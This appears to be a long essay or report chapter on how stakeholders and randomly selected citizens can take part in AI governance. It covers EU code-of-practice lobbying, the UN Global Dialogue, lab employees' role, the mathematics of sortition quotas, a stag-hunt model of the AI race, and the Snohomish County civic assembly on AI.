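Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate lobbying, investigated the process in spring 2025 using interviews with insiders and leaked lobbying papers. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* reports that nearly 400 organisations were approved. About 350 of them had no access to the provider workshops. Nearly half of the companies invited to those workshops were American. Sources said that the other participants never received the promised minutes.

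At the large meetings, participants submitted questions through an app and voted on them, and the AI Office normally considered the top ten. Participants could react with emojis but could not unmute themselves or type in a chat. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council asked officials for a list of participants so that she could find allies. They did not give her one, so she wrote down names from the screen and looked people up afterwards. Some deadlines for requesting a speaking slot on a document passed before the document arrived. Civil society groups did not get their own workshop until after the third draft, when officials told them that only minor changes were still possible.

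Google disagreed, and in January 2025 it complained to the Commission that other stakeholders heavily outweighed the developers. They did outnumber the developers, but the number of seats is a poor measure of influence. Many civil society groups had one or two people to follow the whole process, and some participants did this work in their spare time, whereas a large company has a policy department.

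The text moved towards the companies' position on several points between the second draft, in December 2024, and the third, in March 2025. The second draft listed large-scale illegal discrimination among the risks that providers must assess. Google and Microsoft asked, in identical words, for this to be made optional, and the third draft made it so. On copyright, the second draft required companies to carry out due diligence on data they obtained from others. Under the third, they had to make "reasonable efforts" to get adequate information. The third draft also replaced a ban on uses of a model that infringe copyright with reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of infringing output.

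This sequence suggests that the lobbying worked but doesn't prove it. The Commission had already committed itself to cutting regulation, the US government was also pressing it, and a chair may change a draft because an objection is sound. The campaigners also relied partly on anonymous sources. The Commission denied that anyone had been structurally favoured, according to *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025). Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain saw a compromise, since the AI Act had not required the Commission to include civil society at all.

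The companies had one advantage that doesn't depend on anyone's sources. The code was voluntary, so their refusal to sign it would have largely wasted the year's work. Meta's chief lobbyist said that the company would not sign without significant changes. This is power in Mitchell and his colleagues' sense, and better-run meetings would not have removed it. The Commission and a board of member states approved the code in August 2025. Meta still refused to sign, but other companies accepted the code, including the three named in EPR's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Other Tech Corporations Sign Code of Practice*.

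In June 2025 the two campaign groups took their case to the European Ombudsman, who examines complaints about EU institutions. According to Euronews (2025), they argued that consultants who supported the drafting had conflicts of interest. One of the firms, Wavestone, had won a partner award from Microsoft, and the paying members of another contractor, the think tank CEPS, included Google, Meta and Microsoft. Insiders said that the consultants organised meetings and summarised written comments for the drafters. A person who summarises 400 comments has some influence over which ones the drafters notice. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the campaigners that such ties don't automatically amount to a conflict of interest, though he thought they might be a problem for democratic representation.

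Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, accused the Commission of again giving a few leading American companies privileged access near the end of the process. In February 2026, after a complaint from a member of the European Parliament, the Ombudswoman opened an inquiry into whether the code exempts companies from energy reporting that the Act requires (Digital Policy Alert, *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies between guidelines on AI Act*). Stakeholders could therefore still object to the code after its approval, though it helped to have a parliamentarian make the complaint.

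A similar imbalance exists in the committee that develops technical standards under the AI Act. Membership is formally open to academia and civil society, but most members come from industry, and *Regulating AI Agents* attributes this to a lack of money and awareness in the other two groups. Participation was more balanced in California, where the working group behind *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) received more than 60 responses to its draft, at least a quarter of them from each of academia, industry and civil society. The group then explained how it had used the responses. However, it was writing advice, which companies have less reason to contest than standards that regulators will use to judge them.

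### The UN Global Dialogue

The United Nations tried to include far more people when the General Assembly set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026. ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026) reports that António Guterres, the secretary-general, said it gave every country "a seat at the table" for the first time. According to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, more than 3,000 people came, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, along with more than 1,000 organisations from outside government.

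Six months of consultation before the UN dialogue drew over 1,500 written submissions. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, note with approval that more than half came from Asia and Africa and that civil society sent more than any other group. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, report that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first (developing the skills, computing power and institutions that a country needs to use and govern AI), while most other groups put safety first. This difference is some evidence against the argument that AI policy can be left to governments because they already speak for their people. It isn't conclusive, because a health minister in a poor country may know better than an international campaign group what people there want.

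Governments reserved more plenary time for themselves than for other stakeholders. According to the timetable in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, governments had two hours of plenary on the first morning and the other stakeholders had one. On the second day, governments had another hour and a half, and then both groups shared a closing session of the same length. Thematic discussions filled much of the remaining time and usually ran two at once, so a small delegation had to choose between the discussions on safety and human rights.

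Five civil society coalitions reviewed the event in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). They called it an important start and praised the co-chairs, who came from El Salvador and Estonia, but found that too few women and Indigenous people were heard and that there were too few chances to talk directly with governments. For next time, they asked for clear confirmation for those on the speakers' list, two weeks' notice if a panel's format changes, and help with visas for people from poorer countries, who may otherwise be excluded even if the resolution that created the event calls for inclusion.

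The United Nations required everyone who attended to have a formal affiliation, and people from campaign groups, universities and companies needed a signed letter of nomination on their organisation's letterhead. Private individuals could not attend, but they could contribute in writing beforehand. The woman described earlier, who believes that the labs and the government have secretly agreed to hide what models can do, could have written to the UN. To take part in Geneva, she would have needed a nomination from an organisation that shared or tolerated her beliefs, even though the rule itself took no account of them.

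The Dialogue had no power to bind anyone. According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the co-chairs' summary records four areas of "emerging convergence", including that no single government, company or institution can govern AI alone. Probably no participant would have objected to that. Aneja and Gupta complain that the discussions paid little attention to the responsibility of frontier companies and that the UN lacks the authority to turn discussion into enforceable commitments. They also describe the United States as absent, but Tanner and colleagues record a speech by a White House adviser, so it would be more accurate to say that the United States sent a junior delegation. The General Assembly has authorised only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

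Three weeks before the Geneva meeting, the leaders of the G7, a group of large advanced economies, discussed AI regulation and infrastructure over a working lunch with executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other companies. The Geneva meeting had room for more than 1,000 organisations but no power to decide anything. In Brussels, where the text mattered to the companies, its drafters met with them separately. Two cases don't establish a rule, but a group invited to take part might reasonably ask whether anyone powerful is trying to get into a different meeting.

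### What part should the industry have?

Alexander Buhmann and Christian Fieseler, two scholars of business ethics, argue that it would be a mistake for companies to stay out, because nobody can govern AI well without the industry's knowledge. They think companies have a duty to take part in public deliberation, and they try to work out where corporate participation helps and where it does damage.

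They argue that outsiders can't see what an AI system is doing for several reasons. Sometimes the company hides it on purpose, sometimes only specialists can understand it, and sometimes even the developers don't, because the system's behaviour emerges only in use. Disclosure would deal with deliberate secrecy, and good explanation would help lay people, but neither helps when the experts don't understand the system either. People then have to learn from experience with it, and much of that experience belongs to its users and the people it affects, so a company that wants to understand its own product needs their help.

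No single forum can be open to everyone, well informed and free of domination at once, so Buhmann and Fieseler divide the work among several. Committees of experts, with company staff as active members, would deal with fairly narrow technical questions, such as how much reliability a system gives up to save money. The wider public would judge moral questions and raise problems that the experts had missed. Small bodies of citizens or associations, which they call AI mini-publics, would explain the experts' findings to the public and carry the public's concerns back to the experts. Companies should stay out of the mini-publics as far as possible, because the public can't rely on explanations from someone with a product to sell.

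Outsiders would still have to trust experts whose reasoning they can't follow. Buhmann and Fieseler, borrowing from the political theorist Alfred Moore, suggest that a committee take two votes, the first on its conclusion and the second, among those who lost, on whether their colleagues gave their objections a proper hearing. The second vote would give outsiders some evidence of how fairly the committee treated dissent.

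If the European code had followed this division, providers could have advised on which tests are feasible, but Google and Microsoft would have had no special access to the people deciding whether discrimination belongs on the list of mandatory risks, because that is a moral question. That seems a clear improvement. But moral and technical questions are often combined, as when an evaluator decides how cautious an estimate of risk should be, and a company can present a commercial preference as a technical limit. Buhmann and Fieseler acknowledge that companies have an interest in keeping their information advantage. They suggest using groups convened by the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers and the Future of Life Institute as mini-publics. The first is a professional body for engineers and the second campaigns for particular AI policies, so it isn't obvious that either could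 translate impartially.

### Lab employees

An AI lab's employees don't always agree with the lab, and they are the only participants who know about its unpublished tests and the warnings its managers rejected. Outside evaluators can't ask for a test's results unless someone has told them the test exists. Employees also have power, because their skills are scarce and a lab that loses enough of them falls behind. When more than 1,300 of them called for government support for an international slowdown, they were harder to dismiss as ignorant than most petitioners.

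Many employees own shares in their company or hope to, and confidentiality agreements restrict what they can say. Their knowledge also doesn't give them a special right to decide how much risk other people should bear. They are best placed to report facts, and a convener who wants those facts has to make it safe to share them.

That became a public issue on October 9, 2026, when OpenAI announced it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, October 2026) gives both accounts. OpenAI described the matter as a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out.

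The researchers reject this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with the outside evaluator METR, and he replied that talking to METR was his job. In a joint letter, the three worried that the company's statements about the dismissals were discouraging colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

The two accounts are less contradictory than they sound. A lab protecting its models from theft needs rules about what staff can share outside the company, and a conscientious researcher might break one while doing what an evaluator needs. To judge whether OpenAI acted fairly, an outsider would have to see the messages and the policy, and know how the company had treated similar breaches by staff in other departments. Without that evidence, it would be rash to describe the three as whistleblowers or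 to accept that safety had nothing to do with OpenAI's actions.

Less than a month before the dispute, Sam Altman had pledged to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Whoever is right, that access will be less useful than it appears if a lab alone decides which conversations with an evaluator are a breach of trust, because its staff will sensibly say less than they know. Written rules on what staff may tell evaluators would help, as would someone outside the company to settle disputes about them, and neither would require the lab to publish its secrets.

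### Capture and token participation

Critics accuse stakeholder processes of capture and token participation. Capture means that the best-organised interest takes over the process and uses it to get what it wanted anyway. In token participation, the organisers collect people's views with no intention of letting them change anything that matters. The two are connected, because companies that have captured a process need other people to take part so that it looks respectable.

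Token participation can be hard to recognise from outside. *The EU AI Act in Development Practice* (2025) offers a useful scale for projects that build AI systems. In consultation, a team asks people what they think, as in ordinary user research. In inclusion, stakeholders influence the product. In collaboration, they help to decide what it is for, through a lasting partnership. Consultation becomes token when the organisers describe it as a share in the decision, but not when they are honest about it, because people can then decide whether it's worth their time. The paper also lists questions for developers, including how the process will allow for disagreement and whether people could withdraw without harm.

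There is good evidence of a gap between what organisations recommend and what developers do. For *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) read 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, including UN bodies, governments and campaign groups. Twenty-six of the organisations recommended participation as a way to shift decision-making power towards the people AI affects. The researchers then surveyed 130 people who work on AI commercially and interviewed ten of them.

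Most of those surveyed had involved someone, mainly users, whom 58 per cent had consulted. Their most common motive was to understand what people needed from the product, and only 11 per cent wanted to give agency to those the system affected. While 28 per cent said that their system affected the general public, only 4 per cent named the public among the groups they had involved. Similarly, 32 per cent said that their system affected people who don't use it, but only 11 per cent had involved such people. Participation tended to come after a prototype already existed. None of the interviewees had worked out a system's purpose together with the people it was for, and nearly all said that management had set it. One interviewee had found serious risks to a vulnerable group and reported that managers cared only about the bad press.

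Kallina and colleagues also tested whether developers were more likely to involve a group when they expected the system to affect it, and found no significant difference. This result deserves less weight than the percentages. Four per cent of 130 is about five people, so the test could have detected only a very large difference. The sample was mostly male, British and recruited through an online panel, and it covered AI developers in general, so it can't show how frontier labs behave. But the invitation mentioned stakeholder involvement, which probably attracted people who care about it, so typical practice may well be worse than these results suggest.

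Frontier labs have done more than most of these developers to seek public input, but Cohen and Suzor doubt that this transfers much power to the public. They argue that a company chooses the questions, can leave out whatever would interfere with its business, and decides whether a recommendation is feasible. In their view, people need to be able to contest decisions from outside the company, rather than just be consulted better. That requires the means to organise, a separation of powers so that the company doesn't judge its own conduct, and sources of information that it doesn't control. Outside pressure gives the company a reason to take its own consultations seriously.

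Defenders of stakeholder processes can fairly answer the charge of capture by pointing out that rules no company helped to write may be impossible to follow. Companies will also lobby whether or not anyone invites them, and it is better for them to do so in a meeting with minutes than in private. This answer holds only if the other participants get the minutes, groups that can't otherwise afford to attend get funding, and civil society meets the drafters while they can still change the draft. None of these conditions is difficult to meet, and the Commission had promised some of them.

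Campaigners disagree about how to respond to token participation. Reporters Without Borders walked out of the European process, while others stayed. One that stayed told Corporate Europe Observatory that taking part let the organisers "rubber stamp" the result, but that the minimum standards might fall further if they left. Staying makes sense when a group can still get a sentence or two changed, or can at least tell the public what it saw. A group that leaves no longer sees what happens, though its departure is sometimes the only part of the process that journalists report.

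Travel grants and better meeting minutes would not help people who have no organisation to represent them. A bookkeepers' union can send someone to Brussels, but people who will be robbed by criminals using next year's AI model can't, because they don't yet know they have anything in common. The groups that offer to speak for them are often sincere and well informed, but nobody elected these groups, and they can misjudge what people want as badly as a company can. Choosing participants by lottery would at least reach people whom no organisation had thought to send.

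## The view that a randomly selected public should have a say

Sortition means choosing participants by lottery, usually with quotas so that the group resembles the population. A citizens' assembly is a group chosen this way that hears evidence, deliberates and makes recommendations. Landemore, Audrey Tang, who was Taiwan's first digital minister, and some democracy campaigners want such assemblies to help decide how fast frontier AI develops and what it is for.

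A lottery can reach people whom no organisation represents, such as a night cleaner whose agency uses a model to assign her shifts. An opinion poll would reach her too, and more cheaply. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites a poll in which 57 per cent of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation and 63 per cent favoured a pause in AI development and data-centre construction to put safeguards in place. Austin contrasts these figures with Sam Altman's remark that the world should accept "some bad things happening" for the technology's benefits, and objects that nobody elected him to make that choice. But polls give only broad indications of how people would judge different proposals, as Frazier (2026) notes in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance*. These figures don't show how long a pause people want, or whether they would still want it if it delayed a cancer drug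 or if China carried on. Members of an assembly have time to learn about such complications before they answer.

A lottery is also hard to capture, at least at the start. A company can gain allies in a stakeholder process by funding a think tank that is likely to be invited, but it can't know whom a lottery will pick. Claudia Chwalisz, the founder of DemocracyNext, which promotes assemblies, adds in Denizen's *Citizens assemblies* that members don't have to finance a campaign or worry about re-election. Random selection offers less protection after the draw. Lobbyists then know which hundred people to approach, unless the names stay private. A company can also influence an assembly openly by supplying the experts who brief it.

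Landemore has long argued that a diverse group may reason better than a group of very able people who think alike. She draws on a 2004 paper in which Lu Hong and Scott Page simulated groups searching for the best answer to a problem. Randomly chosen groups tended to beat groups of the best individual performers, because the best performers got stuck in the same places. The result depends on several conditions, including that everyone recognises a better answer when they see it. The mathematician Abigail Thompson has argued that the theorem behind it has no bearing on real groups.

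The condition that panel members recognise a better answer when they hear it is plausible when they are looking for harms that a lab has overlooked. For example, once a nurse explains how tired staff will misuse a model, the others can see that she is right. The condition fails when people disagree about how much risk to accept, because they would not all recognise any one answer as better. On that question, the case for a lottery has to rest on the fairness of giving everyone the same chance of a seat.

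### How organisers fill the seats

If everyone agreed to serve, organisers could simply draw 100 names from the population. Most people decline, so organisers take several steps, which Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021) describe in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies*:

1. They invite thousands of people at random.
2. Those who are willing to serve reply with details such as age, gender and education, and become a pool of volunteers.
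3. The organisers set quotas close to each group's share of the population, such as 19 to 21 women on a panel of 40.
4. A computer randomly selects a panel from the pool that meets every quota.

Suppose organisers send 10,000 letters to fill 100 seats, and 400 people volunteer. Of the volunteers, 60 per cent have degrees, compared with 35 per cent of the population. A simple draw would seat about 60 graduates, so the organisers reserve 35 seats for graduates and 65 for everyone else.

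| | Graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|
| People invited | 3,500 | 6,500 |
| Volunteers | 240 | 160 |
| Seats | 35 | 65 |
| A volunteer's chance of a seat | 35 ÷ 240, about 15% | 65 ÷ 160, about 41% |
| An invited person's chance of a seat | 1% | 1% |

Graduates volunteer more readily than people without degrees, so organisers use quotas to correct the skew. With the quotas, one invited person in a hundred gets a seat in both groups, but a volunteer without a degree has almost three times a graduate's chance of being selected. This difference looks unfair to graduates, but *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (2025) confirms that organisers can't both correct a skewed pool and give every volunteer the same chance.

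Real assemblies use several kinds of quota at once, and selection is harder because each member counts towards all of them. Older software filled the seats one by one, avoiding anyone who seemed likely to make a quota hard to meet later. Flanigan and her colleagues tested it on ten real pools of volunteers. In one, 1,727 people had volunteered for 110 seats, so an equal chance would have been 6.4 per cent, but the person least likely to be chosen had a chance of at most 0.03 per cent. Their program, which makes the lowest chance as high as the quotas allow, raised it to 2.6 per cent.

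In *Maximally Random Sortition*, De Azevedo and Gölz (2026) aim instead to make the draw as random as possible. Their program gives every panel that meets the quotas the same chance of being chosen, and it managed this for 78 of 86 real selection problems. Repeatedly drawing 100 volunteers at random until they met the quotas would give the same result but take impossibly long. Because the quotas alone determine each volunteer's odds, the organisers have no room to favour anyone, and it is hard to guess whom to bribe.

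### What quotas can't correct

Quotas correct imbalances only in the characteristics that organisers ask about, and *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies* (2026) finds it very unclear how organisers should choose these. Few ask about politics, but the organisers of a British panel on energy demand asked about both politics and concern over climate change. *Citizen-informed scenarios to shape energy demand reduction strategies* (2026), which describes the panel, attributes the political imbalance of other assemblies to the lack of such quotas.

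A shortage of people who distrust the government is harder to correct than a political imbalance. In the example above, suppose that 2,000 of the 6,500 people without degrees deeply distrust the government, and that only 16 of them volunteer, compared with 144 of the other 4,500. A representative panel would give the distrustful group about 20 of the 65 seats, but the lottery would give them six or seven while still meeting the education quota exactly. The organisers could add a question about trust and reserve 20 seats, but only 16 people would be available to fill them. Those volunteers may also think quite differently from the distrustful people who threw the letter away.

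Jacquet (2017), in *Explaining non-participation in deliberative mini-publics*, interviewed 34 people who had turned down invitations to three Belgian assemblies. Only about 3 per cent of those invited had accepted. Some of the interviewees had other commitments or preferred to focus on their private lives, some thought they knew too little, and some disliked speaking in groups. Others felt alienated from politics or doubted that the assembly would change anything. Thirty-four interviews are too few to show how common each reason is among the public. But payment, childcare and a better timetable wouldn't address the last two reasons, which the woman who suspects a secret agreement between the labs and the government would probably give.

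Assemblies are also small, as Spada and Peixoto (2025) stress in *The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens’ Assemblies*. If one person in a hundred holds a view, about 37 per cent of random panels of 100 will include nobody who holds it. Members also influence each other, so a second panel with the same quotas and briefing might reach a different conclusion. Peixoto's summary of the article, *New publication*, suggests combining several panels to include people whom a single one misses.

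These defects also affect how people outside the assembly judge its decisions. In a survey experiment with 1,308 participants, *Mini-Publics, (Lack of) Representativeness, and Legitimacy Beliefs* found that people regarded a decision as more legitimate when an assembly had taken part. A slight bias in its membership reduced the gain, and a large bias could remove it.

Organisers of a global assembly must also divide seats between countries. If they shared 1,000 seats by population, India would get about 178, China 173 and the United States 42. Each seat would represent roughly eight million people, so Iceland would have a member in about one assembly in twenty. The two countries whose labs build the leading models would together have little more than a fifth of the seats. This division follows from the all-affected principle if everyone's stake is equal, but an American senator may see it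 as a reason to ignore the assembly's conclusions. If every country had the same number of seats, each would get about five, which would increase Iceland's representation and reduce that of the United States.

### The race as a stag hunt

In September 2026 Landemore and Tang proposed a specific job for a global assembly. The heads of the leading labs had just agreed that the industry should slow down, but each had reason to fear slowing down first. Landemore and Tang see a race between companies inside a race between the United States and China. American labs and officials oppose binding rules mainly by arguing that China would win, so ending the international race would remove the best excuse for the domestic one.

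Landemore and Tang think such a race is closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma, the more common comparison. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a stag hunt, which is named after a parable by Jean-Jacques Rousseau, the hunters will catch a stag and eat for days if they all stay at their posts, but the stag escapes if even one leaves to chase a hare. Nobody prefers the hare, but a hunter who expects the others to leave will take it. For AI, the stag is development slow enough to be safe, and the hare is a temporary lead that might end in disaster for everyone, including the leader.

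The table gives invented values for what a lab gains in each case.

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab slows down | 4 | 0 |
| Lab races | 3 | 2 |

Let *p* be the chance that the rival slows down. Slowing down is then worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. The lab should slow down if 4*p* is greater than *p* + 2, which is true when *p* is above two-thirds. A lab that puts the chance at 60 per cent will race even though it would rather not. A believable report that raises its estimate to 80 per cent will change its decision without any law or penalty. It is harder to reach a high enough chance with more rivals. If each of five rivals is 90 per cent likely to slow down, independently of the rest, the chance that all five do is only 59 per cent.

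If the 3 is replaced with a 5, a lead is worth more than a shared slowdown. Racing is then the better choice whatever the rival does, and reassurance is useless. The proposal therefore depends on how labs and governments value a lead. A government that thinks the danger is exaggerated, or fears a rival's victory more than an accident, is not in a stag hunt. Trump said in China that the United States opposes "anything to control" the technology, according to *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026). That doesn't sound like a government waiting for reassurance, although he may have been bargaining.

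When rivals do want to cooperate, Landemore and Tang argue, they need verification and a witness whom everyone believes. Outside evaluators can verify what a lab is doing, but its rivals won't trust evaluators it hires. A global assembly independent of labs and governments would be the witness, and its thousand members from all over the world would be harder to bribe than one auditing firm. They could not inspect a model themselves, but they could choose the evaluators, question them in public and report whether their account was credible.

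An international agency could also do much of this without a randomly selected assembly. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency already check that governments are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, and no random sample of the public has to confirm their findings. But inspectors have no special standing to decide how much AI development should slow down, because that depends on how much risk people will accept. An assembly has a stronger claim to make that decision than to verify compliance.

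### Three tiers of consultation

A month earlier, Landemore had proposed a worldwide consultation on what AI is for, leading to a kind of global constitution for the technology. Given several years, she would hold in-person meetings in as many countries as possible and finish with a global assembly, much as Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) had suggested in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*. Because there may not be several years, she would start with something faster and less reliable, then improve or replace it as time allowed.

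The fastest tier would use the AI models that people already have. ChatGPT and Meta AI each reach about a billion people a month, and Gemini more than 900 million. Within months, a survey run through these models could collect answers from a large part of humanity on what people want from AI, what AI should never do and who should govern it, and the models could then draft a statement from the answers. The draft could show where regions disagree. Landemore expects more concern about individual privacy in the West, for example, and more about development and control over data in Africa and India.

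In the next tier, people would talk to one another online, with AI facilitators, and correct the draft. The slowest tier would be local and national assemblies in every country, with referendums where possible. They would send their results to a global assembly that could ratify, amend or replace the earlier text.

Landemore acknowledges that the fast tier's participants might not represent humanity, and that the models wouldn't either. She cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 frontier models with people in 88 countries and found that some models gave more secular or more individualist answers than any society. A model that summarises people's answers could also shift them towards its own. Landemore suggests having several models debate and record the positions they abandon, but concedes that a few labs would still control them all.

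Carnegie Endowment (2026) presents AI-assisted synthesis as a way past the limits of panels with tens or hundreds of members, but a larger sample can still be skewed. In 1936 the American magazine *Literary Digest* collected more than two million replies to a mailed poll and predicted that Franklin Roosevelt would lose the presidential election. He won 46 of the 48 states. Similarly, a billion chatbot users include hardly anyone without internet access and few people who refuse to use AI on principle.

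Landemore answers that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and that later generations corrected those constitutions instead of discarding them. The comparison holds only if the slower tiers happen. If money or interest runs out after the fast tier, a few labs will own a document they can call the voice of humanity, even though their own products wrote it from their customers' answers.

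### Objections and replies

Critics doubt that randomly chosen people are competent to judge frontier AI. Specialists should diagnose technical failures, as Xiyue accepts, so the doubt matters mainly for questions about values and acceptable risk. Defenders can reply that most legislators aren't engineers either and manage with advisers. But unlike legislators, an assembly usually relies on advisers chosen by the convener, so much of the worry about its competence is about the convener's choices.

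The convener of an assembly can influence its conclusions by choosing the question, the witnesses and the briefing. An assembly asked only how society should share the benefits of faster AI development has no chance to recommend slowing it down. Conveners could let members change the question and call their own witnesses. They could also require Anthropic and a group that wants a halt to approve the briefing together, which would be slow and contentious but would probably catch most of the slanted passages. Landemore's first tier needs such protection more than any assembly does, since the labs would be asking the questions. She wants the United Nations to convene the final assembly so that companies don't end up controlling a process they began.

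Members of an assembly also lack a mandate, because nobody voted for them and nobody can vote them out. The philosopher Cristina Lafont argues that other citizens have no good reason to defer to them, because if deliberation works, the members have learned things and changed their minds, and no longer think as the public does. Ireland dealt with this well by holding referendums on the recommendations of its assemblies on same-sex marriage and abortion. A national assembly on AI could work the same way, but a global one could not, because there is no global electorate. Landemore's local referendums would only partly solve this problem.

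Assemblies are also slow, and Anthropic's six-week delay might well end before an assembly had finished its reading. Members also leave long-running panels, and the British energy panel had to recruit seven replacements. Xiyue favours setting limits in advance, as with emergency shutdowns. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* proposes citizens' juries that work in parallel and can reconvene quickly. Both ideas suit lasting rules better than decisions about a particular model. A rule that training must wait until outside testers are satisfied will still make sense in two years, when a verdict on next year's model will be out of date.

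The hardest thing to explain is why Washington or Beijing would take any notice of an assembly. Some supporters of assemblies doubt that they would. In *The Case for Local and Regional Public Engagement in Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Verhulst and Chwalisz (2025) point out that no global public authority has the power to enforce a result, and that global assemblies tend to produce vague recommendations. An earlier global assembly on climate change issued a seven-sentence declaration, which included the statement that the Paris Agreement was "humanity's best chance". Verhulst and Chwalisz struggle to find any concrete effect of that assembly beyond a worthwhile experience for participants.

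Landemore compares the force of a global AI constitution to that of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court enforces but which governments and campaigners have cited for decades. She thinks countries that refused to join would lose diplomatic credibility, access to joint safety research and favourable arrangements for chips and computing power. The prospect of those losses might persuade a medium-sized country that has to buy its chips, but it is a weak threat against the United States, whose companies design most advanced chips.

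An assembly would have more influence in Washington if it changed American opinion. *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, 2025) describes an institution that would inform and involve millions of people, so that national leaders faced pressure from their own publics. A congressman might ignore 958 foreigners but listen to 42 ordinary Americans who had heard the case for racing China and rejected it. This would be much harder in China, where the organisers would need the government's permission to recruit, and members who criticised its policy would have to go home afterwards. American officials could then easily dismiss what the Chinese members had said.

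### Designs for a global assembly on AI

Several people have proposed ways to give an assembly someone to report to. Davies's *Global Citizen Deliberation on Artificial Intelligence* sets out five options, based on interviews and workshops in 2024. Citizens could review AI summits and scientific reports, meet in an independent global assembly, hold linked dialogues around the world, contribute through online tools, or discuss AI in assemblies on other subjects.

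*A Citizens Track on AI Governance* (Davies and three co-authors, 2026) focuses on connecting local discussions to international ones. Communities would hold their own assemblies, and bodies such as the UN Global Dialogue would create "docking points", set places in their proceedings for hearing and considering the results. The paper came out on the opening day of the Geneva meeting (University of Sheffield, *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN*, 2026). In September the proposal's supporters were still designing a toolkit for the local assemblies, according to the campaign's website, Citizens' Track on AI.

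Other designs would give randomly selected people direct power over companies. In Democracy Without Borders' *Why Davos attendees should be backing a Global Citizens’ Assembly*, Landemore and Rich Wilson recall a proposal that a worldwide assembly should replace or join the appointed members of OpenAI's board. They contrast it with the view of Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who would rather let existing companies define reasonable limits. Tech Policy Press' *Earning a social license for transformative AI* proposes a council of randomly selected citizens that would approve a few "constitutions", documents that set out the values a model should follow. A company would have to adopt one of them to win federal contracts.

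| Design | Who takes part | What gives the result force |
|---|---|---|
| Three tiers (Landemore) | AI users, then online groups, then assemblies in every country and a global one | Reputation, and loss of benefits for those who refuse |
| Witness to a slowdown (Landemore and Tang) | A global assembly independent of labs and governments | Rivals' belief in what it reports |
| Citizens' track (Davies) | Community assemblies linked to world meetings | A promise by those meetings to consider the results |
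| Local and regional assemblies (Verhulst and Chwalisz) | Residents of a city, region or the EU | The authority that convenes them |
| Assembly on OpenAI's board (Democracy Without Borders) | People selected from all over the world | The board's control of the company |
| Constitution council (Tech Policy Press) | Randomly selected citizens of one country | Access to federal contracts |

The designs at the top of the table include the most people and have the least power to make anyone comply. The citizens' track would reach L1 on the scale that Ovadya and colleagues use, because the UN could hear the results without having to act on them. The constitution council would come close to L3 for a company that depends on government business, though it would give the rest of the world no say. It would also need an administration willing to write the rule into its contracts, and the assembly on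 OpenAI's board would need OpenAI to give up the seats.

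## How the public has been consulted on AI, and what came of it

A county, several companies and a number of researchers have tried smaller versions of the global assemblies on AI that Landemore and Davies want, though nobody has yet held a global one. Some have also polled people after a weekend of discussion or had AI models interview them. These trials provide evidence on two disputed questions, whether ordinary people reach informed judgments about AI and whether decision-makers act on those judgments. The evidence on the first is patchy but fairly encouraging, but there is much weaker evidence that anyone acts on the results, especially for frontier models.

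### The civic assembly in Snohomish County

Snohomish County, in the Seattle metropolitan area, has more than 870,000 residents. In 2025 two local broadcasters, Cascade PBS and KNKX, reported that city staff in Washington State were using ChatGPT to answer residents' emails, write speeches and draft policy. Partly in response, the county council backed a civic assembly, which is another name for a citizens' assembly, on how the county should use AI. Civic Genius, a nonprofit, organised it with money from five foundations. KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) and *A New Way to Hear from the Public* describe the steps:

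1. Civic Genius mailed 15,000 letters and delivered about 250 more by hand to social service organisations and care providers, to reach people with no permanent address.
2. A computer program picked 40 of the volunteers so that the group resembled the county in age, gender, race and geography.
3. On the first weekend, in May, members questioned experts and studied a list of the AI tools that the county already used.
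4. On the second, they acted out scenes, such as a caller with a heart attack trying to get help from an obtuse AI phone operator. They then wrote proposals and stuck them on the walls for others to annotate.
5. On the third, in June, they edited the proposals and voted on them anonymously. A recommendation needed 80 per cent support to pass.

The organisers offered members $500 for about 40 hours, along with childcare. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* gives the number of participants as 40, but 32 people attended the first day and 29 voted at the end.

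They passed 35 recommendations. Among other things, they wanted the county to tell residents when they are dealing with an AI system, to leave final decisions to humans, and to have an employee check any algorithmic result that harms a resident. They also proposed an oversight board of independent experts, residents and county staff. The only recommendation to pass unanimously was, roughly, that the county should use AI only where it is the best solution. A high threshold tends to favour statements like this, which hardly anyone could object to. It also stopped a more contentious recommendation, that the county should not use AI to replace whole departments or types of job. That one got 23 of 29 votes (79 per cent), one short of passing.

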